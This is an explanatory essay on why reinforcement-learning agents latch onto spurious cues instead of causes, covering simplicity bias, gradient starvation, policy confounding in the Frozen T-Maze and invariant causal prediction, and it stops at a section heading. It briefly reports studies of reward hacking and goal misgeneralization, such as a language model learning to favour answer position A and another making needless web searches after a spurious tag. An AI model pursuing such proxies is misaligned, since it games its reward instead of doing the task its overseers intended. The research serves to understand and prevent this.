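# Why reinforcement-learning agents pick up spurious correlations while people look for causes

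## Rewards, correlations and causes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program to increase its total reward. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots, and more recently to refine language models. A well-documented weakness is that the program may come to rely on a cue that accompanies success without causing it (a spurious correlation), and fail when the cue no longer accompanies success. People in the same position seem to look more often for what causes success.

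### The reinforcement-learning loop

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial, gives the standard description of reinforcement learning, in which an agent interacts with an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The environment then changes and sends back a reward. This repeats until the trial, or episode, ends. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, written π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ.

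A reinforcement-learning agent is trained to increase its return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Later rewards usually count for less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The best policy has the highest expected return, which in practice means the highest average return over the episodes the agent meets in training.

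REINFORCE, one of the simplest training procedures, shows how a reward changes a network. The agent plays through an episode with its current policy. For each action aₖ the procedure computes the return Gₖ that followed, subtracts a baseline b (roughly, the return one would have expected anyway), and shifts the parameters. Apart from a discounting term, the rule is

θ ← θ + η Σₖ (Gₖ − b) ∇ log π(aₖ | oₖ)

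Here ∇ log π(aₖ | oₖ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable after that observation, and η is a small step size. The action becomes more likely if things went better than expected and less likely if they went worse. Suppose a robot turned left on seeing a certain image and did well. The update makes turning left more probable given that image. It also makes turning left more probable given images that resemble it, because the network uses the same parameters for every image. The reward does not specify which images count as resembling it.

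The same loop describes language models. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the model as the agent and its behaviour as the policy, and the environment responds to that behaviour with a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model serves as the environment.

### Correlation, confounding and intervention

Two things are correlated when learning about one changes the probability of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) retells Richard Jeffrey's example of a drop in air pressure that makes the mercury in a barometer fall and, shortly afterwards, causes a storm. Storms are more probable when the mercury has fallen, so the barometer is a good predictor of them. The air pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes its two effects correlate although neither affects the other.

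In this arrangement, the barometer reading does not help predict a storm once the pressure is known: P(storm | pressure, mercury) = P(storm | pressure). But the same equality would hold in a chain where the mercury changed the pressure and the pressure changed the weather, so it can't rule out that chain. Someone who has never measured the pressure can't check the equality at all.

An intervention gets round both difficulties. To intervene on a variable, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), is to set its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system as it was. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the intervention erases the arrows that point into the variable and keeps all the others:

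```
Undisturbed:     mercury falls  <--  pressure drops  -->  storm

Intervention:    mercury falls       pressure drops  -->  storm
                 (drawn down
                  by hand)
```

Forcing the mercury in a barometer down by hand does not cause a storm, but lowering the air pressure, if anyone could do it, would both lower the mercury and cause a storm. A randomised drug trial works on the same principle. A coin toss decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, as they normally would.

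The probability of Y among cases where X happened to be x is written P(Y | X = x), and the probability of Y when someone sets X to x is written P(Y | do(X = x)). *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with scurvy. The first probability describes the health of the sailors who ate fruit, and the second describes the health of a crew who all had to eat it. The two could differ a good deal if the fruit-eaters were mostly officers with better quarters. A causal mechanism is the process by which some variables bring about another, described so that it predicts the results of interventions.

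### The lamp and the button

In a hypothetical experiment, a robot is in a room with two sites, left and right. Before each trial, an experimenter tosses a coin to choose a site, fixes a button there, and hangs a lit lamp above it. The robot sees the whole room through its camera, drives to one site, and pushes at whatever is there. If it pushes the button, a hatch opens and the robot receives a reward of 1; otherwise it receives 0.

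Consider two policies. "Press the button" means driving to the site that has the button. "Go to the lamp" means driving to the lit site and pushing there. Their average rewards per trial are easy to work out:

| Policy | Training: lamp always above the button | Lamp over a random site | Lamp always over the empty site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Go to the lamp | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

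The experimenter's coin toss is the confounder because it determines both where the lamp hangs and where a push will open the hatch, so the two locations correlate perfectly. "Go to the lamp" is a shortcut, a learned behaviour that succeeds in training by relying on a spurious correlation. Moving the lamp to the empty site just once would have distinguished this policy from "go where a push opens the hatch".

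Unlike the barometer-watcher, the robot acts. Deng and colleagues point out that an agent learning from its own current behaviour can measure the total effects of its actions directly, because its actions are interventions. That does not help here. In the training room, driving to the lit site does open the hatch every time, and the robot has varied its own position but has never moved the lamp.

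If the robot had an arm, it might have moved the lamp by accident, since most training procedures include some random exploration. But the right accident can be rare. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, analyse a small environment in which the revealing state lies at the end of n correct choices between two actions. Random behaviour reaches it with a probability on the order of 1/2ⁿ, which for ten choices is about one trial in a thousand. A robot that already earns 1.0 per trial also has nothing to gain from a deliberate experiment, and at γ = 0.99 each step spent on the lamp reduces its return by one per cent. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, even policies with a memory of past observations typically do not plan actions to gather information, because they do not explicitly represent their own uncertainty.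 Information-gathering behaviour can arise from meta-learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one.

### What decides when reward cannot

Two policies that choose the same action after every observation in training earn the same return there, whatever the reward function, so more training of the same kind does not separate them. In the REINFORCE rule, once the robot earns 1.0 on every trial, the baseline is also 1.0. The difference between reward and baseline is then zero, and the parameters stop changing, whichever of the two policies they encode. If the lamp hung over the wrong site in one training trial out of a hundred, following it would earn an average of 0.99 against 1.0 for the other policy, which would give training a weak signal to separate them.

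Agents can also learn spurious correlations from correct rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses "goal-environment ambiguity" to describe goals that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. For example, an agent trained on labels that are always right may learn to predict either the right label or the label a human engineer would give. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A learned to pursue that position, even though every reward it received was accurate. For game-playing agents, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates "distinguishing" levels, where the true goal and a substitute call for different behaviour, from levels where both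 call for the same behaviour. A level with the lamp over the empty site is a distinguishing level.

If reward does not determine which explanation a learner adopts, its inductive bias must. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one explanation to another when the data fit both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images, based on shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or location. People typically go by shape. The network, in which every unit receives input from every pixel, went by location, and it did no better than random guessing when the positions no longer matched the categories. A convolutional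 network trained on the same images could not have used location this way, because its architecture applies the same small filters all over an image.

They list architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure as sources of inductive bias. The lamp room can illustrate the effect of the optimisation procedure. Suppose the robot's policy is a very simple network that adds up one weighted vote from each cue, with both weights starting at zero. The lamp is bright and gives a signal of strength 3 towards its side, while the button is small and gives a signal of strength 1. REINFORCE changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so the lamp's weight grows three times as fast. A vote is weight times signal, so the lamp's vote becomes nine times as large. In training both votes point the same way, so this difference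 doesn't affect which side the robot favours. When the lamp is over the empty site, the votes conflict and the robot favours the lamp because it is brighter, even though both cues predicted the reward equally well in training. Real networks are far more complicated, but it remains true that how easily a learner picks up a cue is a separate question from whether the cue has anything to do with the outcome. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), best known for an agent that learned to run to the place where a coin had always been, likewise concludes that what an agent learns in such cases depends mostly on inductive biases.

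Prior knowledge, which a learner brings to a task from evolution, earlier experience or pretraining, can also break the tie. An adult entering the lamp room already knows that buttons operate things and that lamps mostly just give light. How the tie is broken does not affect the score as long as the room stays the same, but it matters under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a learner was trained and those in which it is used. Tests that draw new trials from the training conditions therefore cannot detect a shortcut, however many trials they include.

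### Three claims

The contrast between agents and people contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The claim about agents is that reward training favours spurious cues, which is stronger than saying that agents can learn them. Over many training runs, a learner with no preference between lamp and button would still end up following the lamp about half the time. Evidence for a preference has to come from tasks that also offered a valid cue, with a count of how often agents followed the spurious one instead.

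People tend to look for causes, but there are exceptions. Deng and colleagues start from the premise that humans grasp causality from a young age, but Geirhos and colleagues find that living learners take shortcuts too. Students pass multiple-choice exams by rote, and laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart were in fact smelling the paint. Success can also be hard to interpret. The adult who goes straight to the button without testing anything may be relying only on prior knowledge, so an experiment has to be designed to distinguish prior knowledge from causal inquiry.

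The remaining claim, that causal knowledge carries over better to changed conditions, depends on what changes. Knowing a mechanism helps when that mechanism stays the same. The table above seems to support the claim only because the change left the wiring alone. Suppose the experimenter instead disconnects the button, connects the hatch to a pressure plate under the lamp, and hangs the lamp over the empty site. Now "press the button" earns 0 and "go to the lamp" earns 1.0. Anyone testing the claim therefore has to state what changed and what did not.

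The word "agent" also covers two kinds of learner. An agent trained from scratch is a network that starts from random values and learns only from its task. A language-model agent starts as a model pretrained on a great deal of human writing and acts over many steps, often after further training by reward. Pretraining does not always protect it from irrelevant cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a mix of factual questions, where a web search helps, and mathematical ones, where it does not. They attached an irrelevant tag to every factual question. When they later put a tag resembling a web-index label on grade-school arithmetic problems, the share of problems on which the model searched the web rose from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent. Accuracy was 84.4 per cent without the tag and 83.0 per cent with it, so the habit would hardly have affected a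 reward for correct answers. Tags that looked like computer code, attached to the same factual questions, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The model's existing associations with searching appear to have made the false cue easier to learn.

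## Theory of how reward training settles on spurious cues

When a cue and a cause predict reward equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it relies on. Theorists have described two ways it can come to rely on the cue. First, gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to improve the score, tends to pick up the feature that is easiest to extract and then learn little about the others. Second, as an agent's policy settles, its data covers fewer kinds of situation, and a cue that used to be unreliable can become perfectly reliable within them.

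### Simplicity bias

Much of the theory comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce the labels on a fixed set of examples, because experimenters can control the cues exactly in that setting. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) made pictures by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture. The networks used only the digit, and substituting a different photograph did not change their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that larger networks and ensembles of networks did the same.

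Shah and colleagues also used artificial data made of separate blocks of numbers, so that they could measure simplicity without relying on human impressions. They defined a block's simplicity by how few straight-line pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that block alone. When they scrambled the simplest block, the trained networks' score fell to 0.5, which is chance. When they scrambled all the other blocks instead, the score stayed at a perfect 1.0. This happened with three network architectures, and adding more of the complex blocks did not reduce the networks' reliance on the simplest one.

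The cues in these experiments predicted the label equally well, so simplicity only had to break a tie. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) independently varied how well a feature predicts the label (its predictivity) and how easy it is to extract (its availability). Deep networks relied on available features more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and sometimes favored a more available feature over a more predictive one. This is evidence that they prefer available features even when the cues are not equally predictive.

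### Gradient starvation

A network can stop learning a useful feature that is still present in every example. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Starvation* that this happens because a network learns from its errors, and mastering the first feature eliminates those errors.

When a network is trained with cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for classification, an example whose right answer gets probability p pushes on the network's output with a strength of 1 − p. Once one feature has brought p to 0.99, the push is a hundredth of its maximum. It shrinks for every feature in the example, including those the network has barely begun to learn. In reward training, if the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the average push is p(1 − p), which also vanishes as p approaches 1.

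The simple robot in the lamp room, with signals of strength 3 from the lamp and 1 from the button, learns less about the button, the valid cue, than it would without the lamp. If the policy turns votes into probabilities by the usual logistic rule, the robot chooses the correct side 99 per cent of the time once the total vote reaches about 4.6. The lamp's vote grows nine times as fast as the button's, so it supplies 4.1 of that total and the button only 0.5. If the robot had trained without a lamp, the button's vote alone would have had to reach 4.6 for the same accuracy. After training with the lamp, the robot finds the button 61 per cent of the time if the lamp is removed, and 2 to 3 per cent of the time if the lamp is hung over the empty site.

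Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by this kind of dependence. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i, and let zⱼ* be how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Making feature i stronger weakens the network's response to feature j. For the robot, the button's vote at 99 per cent is 4.6 / (s² + 1), where s is the strength of the lamp, so the vote falls as s rises. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs when one of two features is stronger and the training examples mix them. The proof covers two-class problems with networks so wide that their output is almost linear in their parameters.

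Ordinary networks don't meet those assumptions, so the experiments matter. In one, a network had to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9) in coloured images. Colour matched the label 80 or 90 per cent of the time in training but only 10 per cent of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75 per cent. Ordinary training produced a test score of 23.7 per cent. Replacing the usual penalty on large parameters with a penalty on large outputs raised the score to 68.4 per cent. The new penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident, so the training examples go on producing gradient.

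Both networks scored 9.4 per cent on coloured images with no digit in them, so both were following the colour, but the second had also learned the shapes. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the situation to learning chess from a book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A learner who follows the arrows makes no further errors from which to learn chess. The researchers' remedy is less complete than the score suggests, because they tuned the penalty using the test condition, which would be unknown in practice. Colour was also the better predictor in training, so preferring it was statistically correct there.

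### When the easy cue loses its hold

Counterexamples can help even when they are rare. Once a network has learned a shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no gradient. The network still gets the exceptions wrong, so they produce a lot, which favours learning the valid rule. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) found that when exceptions were a small minority, they produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the other examples. Some one-layer models relied on the shortcut anyway, and the two groups of examples pulled their parameters in nearly opposite directions throughout training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a network can fit the exceptions in its training set almost perfectly while shortcut features still dominate its output, so it gets new exceptions wrong.

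How much data would it take to dislodge a shortcut? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. Their idealised learner chooses the rule p with the lowest total cost:

L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of bits per example that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. A shortcut takes few bits to describe. The learner can still favour a valid but complicated rule if it predicts better and there are enough examples for the savings to outweigh its longer description. If that description is 1,000 bits longer and the rule saves a tenth of a bit per example, the learner switches to it at 10,000 examples. In experiments with coloured digits, real networks changed from one feature to another in the order the theory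 predicted.

In the lamp room, the valid rule saves nothing per example, so N can never be large enough for the learner to prefer it. Marty and colleagues also point out that, with a great deal of data, a learner may abandon the valid rule for an even more complicated one that exploits peculiarities of the training environments. Simplicity bias protects against cues of that sort.

The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects which cue a network relies on. Ordinary gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while a newer optimiser called Muon learns them together. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, placing it differently for each digit so that its position identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on it less than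 Muon did, because the shape of the digit was the stronger feature. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. Simplicity bias therefore does harm only where the false cue is the strong or simple one. Designers of reinforcement-learning networks sometimes want more of it, as in *SimBa* (2024), which uses simplicity bias to scale up the number of parameters.

### The Frozen T-Maze

The theory so far takes the training data as given. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data, and its policy can make a cue reliable that was not reliable before. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. Their main example is a small grid maze:

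```
                   upper path  ----- (ice) ----->  green goal
                 /                    |  ^
start: signal                         |  |
                 \                    v  |
                   lower path  ----- (ice) ----->  purple goal

(The ice is there only in the test.)
```

The agent sees a green or purple signal only in the first cell, but it always sees its own location and can remember past observations. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal's colour, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for every step.

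Early in training the agent wanders, and it may reach any given cell after either signal. It can't infer the correct goal from its location, so it has to remember the signal. The penalty for each step then pushes it towards short routes. It learns to go up after a green signal and down after a purple one, and the two routes share no cells after the start. From then on, an agent on the upper path has always seen green, so it can forget the signal, steer by location alone and still earn the highest possible return. If the two routes shared a later cell, the agent could not choose the correct goal there from location alone.

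Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a popular method that learns only from episodes played under the current policy. They tested the agents in a maze with ice in the middle, which made agents on the upper path slide to the lower one and vice versa. If an agent sees green, slides to the lower path and steers by location, it carries on to the purple goal and loses a point. Returns rose at first in both the training maze and the icy one, then fell in the icy maze as the agents committed to their routes. The ice left the correct goal unchanged and only put agents in positions that they could have reached in the original maze but no longer did. Nobody built a false cue into the maze, unlike in the coin-collecting agent's levels, where the designers always put the coin in the same place.

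To find out what the agents were using, the researchers swapped the signal in each agent's memory and measured how much its choice of action changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference at the end of the upper path, where the agent has to pick a goal. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the effect at the starting cell had grown. This differs from gradient starvation, in which the network never properly learns the valid feature, because these agents learned to use the signal when picking a goal and later lost the ability.

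### How the policy acts as a confounder

The formal account starts from what an agent's network keeps and what it discards. A state s is everything the agent has observed so far that might matter. A representation Φ(s) keeps some of those variables and drops the rest. It is Markov if it loses nothing that bears on rewards or on what happens next. For every state s, action a and next state s′,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)  and  Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

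A Markov representation is minimal if dropping any more variables would break these equations. In the maze, the minimal representation consists of the original signal and the current location.

A representation is π-Markov if the same equations hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there; they need not hold elsewhere. It is π-minimal if removing any more variables would break those equations. Under the best policy in the maze, location alone is π-minimal from the first step onwards. If the policy is to stand still, even a representation with no variables is π-Markov, because nothing ever changes.

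A policy confounds a representation when observing the variables in it and setting them from outside lead to different predictions:

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or when the same inequality holds for the next state. Here do(Φ(s)) means fixing the variables that Φ keeps and considering every state that shares those values, including states the policy never visits. An agent that reaches the green goal under the trained policy gets +1. An agent placed at the green goal from outside gets +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

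The structure resembles that of the barometer and the storm:

```
Random moves:     location                         goal colour --> which goal pays

Trained policy:   location <-- first move <-- signal <-- goal colour --> which goal pays
```

When the agent moves at random, its later location doesn't depend on the signal. The trained policy makes location depend on the signal, so location becomes a stand-in for the colour of the goal. Suau and colleagues call the policy the confounder because it influences both the agent's current and future observations.

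They also prove that whenever a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, policy confounding is the reason. Without confounding, the equations would also hold in unvisited states. The smaller representation would then be fully Markov, so the larger one could not have been minimal. A policy can even make an irrelevant variable sufficient. If an agent always starts in the same cell of an unchanging maze and always makes the same moves, it can choose its next move from the time step alone.

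### Remedies and their limits

If narrow experience causes the problem, broader experience should help. Suau and colleagues compared PPO with DQN, a method that stores past experiences in a buffer and learns from a mixture of old and new ones. DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 experiences kept performing well in the icy maze. Performance declined with a buffer of 10,000, which soon held only experiences from recent policies, but recovered when the agents kept choosing random actions 10 per cent of the time. PPO agents also stayed robust in this maze when the researchers replaced 20 per cent of their actions with random ones.

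Random actions did not help agents in another task, Key2Door, in which an agent picks up a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. The agent learns to assume it has the key whenever it is near the door, so it fails when it starts there without the key. Suau and colleagues say they have no complete solution to policy confounding. Random actions can be dangerous with real equipment, and too many of them change which policy is best. The three test environments are all small grids built to expose the problem, so the results don't show how common it is in realistic tasks.

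Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a standard part of many training procedures already counteracts policy confounding. Some versions of REINFORCE and PPO weight each action by Q(s, a), the return expected after it. Others use the advantage, Q(s, a) minus the average value of the situation as the agent represents it. (The baseline in REINFORCE plays the role of that average.) Suau shows that the advantage equals

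(1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

where Q̃ is the average value of the alternatives that share the same representation. The first factor shrinks the weight of common cases and preserves that of rare ones. For an agent next to the door that represents only its location, Suau calculated these values:

| Chance of the best action at each step | Visits without the key | Advantage of going to the door with the key | Advantage of going to the door without it |
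|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | almost none | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With raw Q-values, the corresponding weights are always 1 and 0, so training rewards the habit and never directly penalises the mistake. In all three grid environments, agents trained on advantages did well when Suau forced them off their usual paths, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly. Many implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch, which removes this benefit. Suau suspects this is why PPO failed in the earlier experiments, and agents trained on rescaled advantages did fail again in Key2Door.

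The second column of the table shows a limit to this remedy and probably explains why random actions did so little in Key2Door. Even an agent that takes the best action only 70 per cent of the time has the key on 98 per cent of its visits. A weight of −0.994 has no effect on training if the case it applies to never comes up. Larger batches include more of the rare cases. They helped agents trained on Q-values in two of the three environments but had little effect in the third, the Frozen T-Maze. Suau does not claim that advantages guarantee a causal representation, or that the result extends to complex tasks.

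### Whether acting is already intervening

An agent's actions are interventions, so one might expect its data to reveal causes. Schulte and Poupart (2024) make this objection precise in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. They distinguish online learning, in which an agent learns from its own actions, from offline learning, in which it often learns from a record of someone else's.

One of their examples is an athlete who shoots only when close to the goal and healthy. An injured player never scores, and a healthy one scores with half of the shots. A coach who cannot see injuries observes that half of all shots go in. If the coach ordered a player near the goal to shoot, however, the chance would be only a quarter, because the player is injured half the time. Health is a confounder for the coach but not for the athlete, who knows about the injury. In general, an agent learning online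 has access to everything its own choices depend on, so no hidden common cause can link its actions to its rewards. Schulte and Poupart prove that in this setting

P(R | o, a) = P(R | o, do(a))

where o is what the agent observes. The same holds for what happens next and for the long-run value of each action.

The result is correct, but it does not answer the question about cues, because the do-operator applies to the action and not to the observation. In the lamp room, the equation covers do(drive left) but not do(lamp on the left). Suau and colleagues instead apply the do-operator to the representation. Because these interventions differ, policy confounding can arise in online learning even though Schulte and Poupart's equation holds there. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats choosing where to intervene as a separate learning task.

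Learning the effects of actions also requires a policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen after every possible history, π(a | h) > 0, according to *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021). Training tends to undermine this, because exploration reduces reward. The DQN agents in *Bad Habits* began by acting entirely at random, but in the standard set-up they stopped exploring after 20,000 steps.

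Informative accidents can disappear faster than exploration does. Suppose an agent has four possible moves, picks one at random a fraction ε of the time, and leaves its usual path only if it makes two particular wrong moves in a row. The chance of starting this detour at any step is (ε/4)². That is one in 1,600 when ε is 0.1 and one in 160,000 when ε is 0.01, so a tenfold cut in exploration makes the detour a hundred times rarer. By then the agent has precise estimates of the effects of its usual actions in its usual places, but gets almost no new evidence about anything else.

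### Learning by copying

A learner that only copies demonstrations lacks even the protection that acting gives. In imitation learning, a network learns to predict what an expert did from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive this way. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

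The light is an effect of braking, yet it predicts braking because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. The earlier braking is the confounder, since it turns on the light and also makes braking now likely. Schulte and Poupart add that the same confusion can arise when the data record the braking and the light in the same time step, because the light then looks like something the driver saw before deciding. When the network drives on its own, the light is off until the network brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking.

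Extra information can therefore make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in several standard control tasks and video games. Networks given this information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite other researchers' experiment in a realistic driving simulator. A network given the car's past path predicted the expert better than one without it, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average) and covered roughly half the distance.

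Their remedy is to train a single network that can act on any hypothesis about which observed variables matter. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ such hypotheses. They then either ask the expert about situations in which the hypotheses disagree, or let the network drive under different hypotheses and favour those that earn the most reward. A driver that waits for the brake light to come on before braking will soon do badly. The problem also arises outside imitation, and *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) studies it in agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded rewards.

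Whether acting exposes a false cue depends on how the agent's behaviour affects that cue. The brake light stops being a useful guide as soon as the imitator drives, because the light depends on the imitator's own braking. The lamp stays above the button whatever the robot does, so driving around never reveals that the lamp is a false cue. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent's location depends on its behaviour, and an agent that wandered would soon find location unreliable. But the trained policy keeps to the two paths on which location is a perfect guide.

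## Theory of when causal mechanisms carry over to new conditions

Knowledge of a mechanism stops helping once that mechanism changes, as with the rewired hatch in the lamp room. Theorists have worked out when a causal predictor is the safest choice, how much performance it gives up in ordinary conditions, and what an agent must have learned if it copes with many different changes. They have also proved that a popular method for finding stable relations in data can fail to find them.

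### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable in a system. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the equation for a variable Xᵢ as

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(Pa(Xᵢ), Nᵢ)

Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the parents of Xᵢ, meaning the variables that affect it directly. Nᵢ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. The arrow replaces an equals sign because the right side determines the left side and not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives a diagram like the one for the barometer. The lamp room needs five equations:

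```
coin    <-  left or right, with equal chance
button  <-  coin
lamp    <-  coin
push    <-  the robot's policy, given the button and the lamp
hatch   <-  open if push = button, otherwise closed
```

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. Hanging the lamp over the empty site replaces the third line with "the opposite of the coin". Connecting the hatch to a plate under the lamp replaces the last line.

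Modularity, also called autonomy, is the assumption about the world that one equation can change while the others stay the same. It can fail for a particular model. If the lamp's heat made the button stick, moving the lamp would also affect the hatch, and the last line above would be wrong because it leaves out one of the hatch's causes.

### The invariance property

Modularity has a useful consequence for prediction. Suppose someone wants to predict Y and knows all its direct causes. The equation for Y contains only those causes and Y's own noise. Interventions elsewhere may change how often each combination of causes occurs, but they do not change how Y responds to a given combination. For any two environments e and f,

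Pₑ(Y | Pa(Y)) = P_f(Y | Pa(Y))

A relation is invariant if it stays the same across a stated set of environments. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove for linear models that the equation for a variable Y has the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment if no intervention changes that equation.

The property holds only if the interventions leave Y's own equation unchanged and the set of direct causes is complete. In the basic version, there must also be no hidden variable that influences both Y and its causes. Indirect causes cannot replace direct ones. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, then P(stroke | drug) will change when a second medicine blocks the drug's effect on blood pressure, but P(stroke | blood pressure) need not change.

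### A river and its gauge

A small example shows why the invariance property is useful. Let X₁ be the rainfall in some hills, Y the level of the river below them, and X₂ the reading on a gauge in the river, each measured as a difference from its average.

```
X1  <-  noise of variance 1
Y   <-  X1 + N,   where N has variance 1
X2  <-  Y + M,    where M has variance v
```

The rain is a cause of the river level, and the gauge reading is an effect of it. Each gives an estimate of Y. The rainfall misses by N, with variance 1, and the gauge misses by M, with variance v. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each in inverse proportion to its variance, which gives

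Ŷ = v/(1 + v) · X₁ + 1/(1 + v) · X₂

with a mean squared error of v/(1 + v). In training the gauge is accurate, with v = 0.25. The best predictor is then 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂, and its error is 0.2. The causal predictor, X₁ alone, has an error of 1, which is five times as large.

Now let the gauge deteriorate while the predictor keeps its trained weights. Substituting the equations gives

Y − 0.2·X₁ − 0.8·X₂ = 0.2·N − 0.8·M

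so the error is 0.04 + 0.64v. The last column below shows the error of a forecaster who knows the new v and recalculates the weights.

| Variance of gauge error, v | Trained predictor | Causal predictor | Best predictor for that v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (training) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 16.04 | 1 | 0.96 |

The trained predictor still does better than the causal predictor when v is 1, but does far worse when v is 25. The two do equally well when v is 1.5, which is six times the original variance of the gauge's error.

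The argument for the causal predictor is that it has the smallest worst-case error. Any predictor that gives the gauge a nonzero weight b has an error of at least b²v, which grows without limit as v grows. Among predictors that ignore the gauge, X₁ is the best, and its error stays at 1 whatever happens to the gauge. Arjovsky and colleagues apply the same idea by scoring a predictor on its largest error over all environments. They allow interventions that replace the equations of the other variables in any way, as long as Y keeps the same average response to its causes and its noise stays within a finite range. For example, an intervention could make the gauge stick at a reading of 10, which would raise the trained predictor's error to 65.64. Under these rules, a predictor has the best possible score if and only if it uses just the direct causes of Y.

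Ignoring the gauge is the best policy only if there is no limit to how bad the gauge can get. If an engineer could guarantee that v never exceeds 1, the safest predictor would give rain and gauge equal weight, and its largest error would be 0.5, half that of the causal predictor. If the guarantee were only that v ≤ 25, the safest weight on the gauge would fall to 1/26 and the largest error would rise to 0.96.

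The causal predictor is also vulnerable to changes in the equation for Y. Suppose a new dam holds back so much water in wet weather that the river now falls when it rains (Y ← −X₁ + N). The causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 5, while the trained predictor's error rises only from 0.2 to 0.36, because the gauge still measures the river. Similarly, following the lamp became the better policy once the hatch was rewired.

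### Using invariance to find causes

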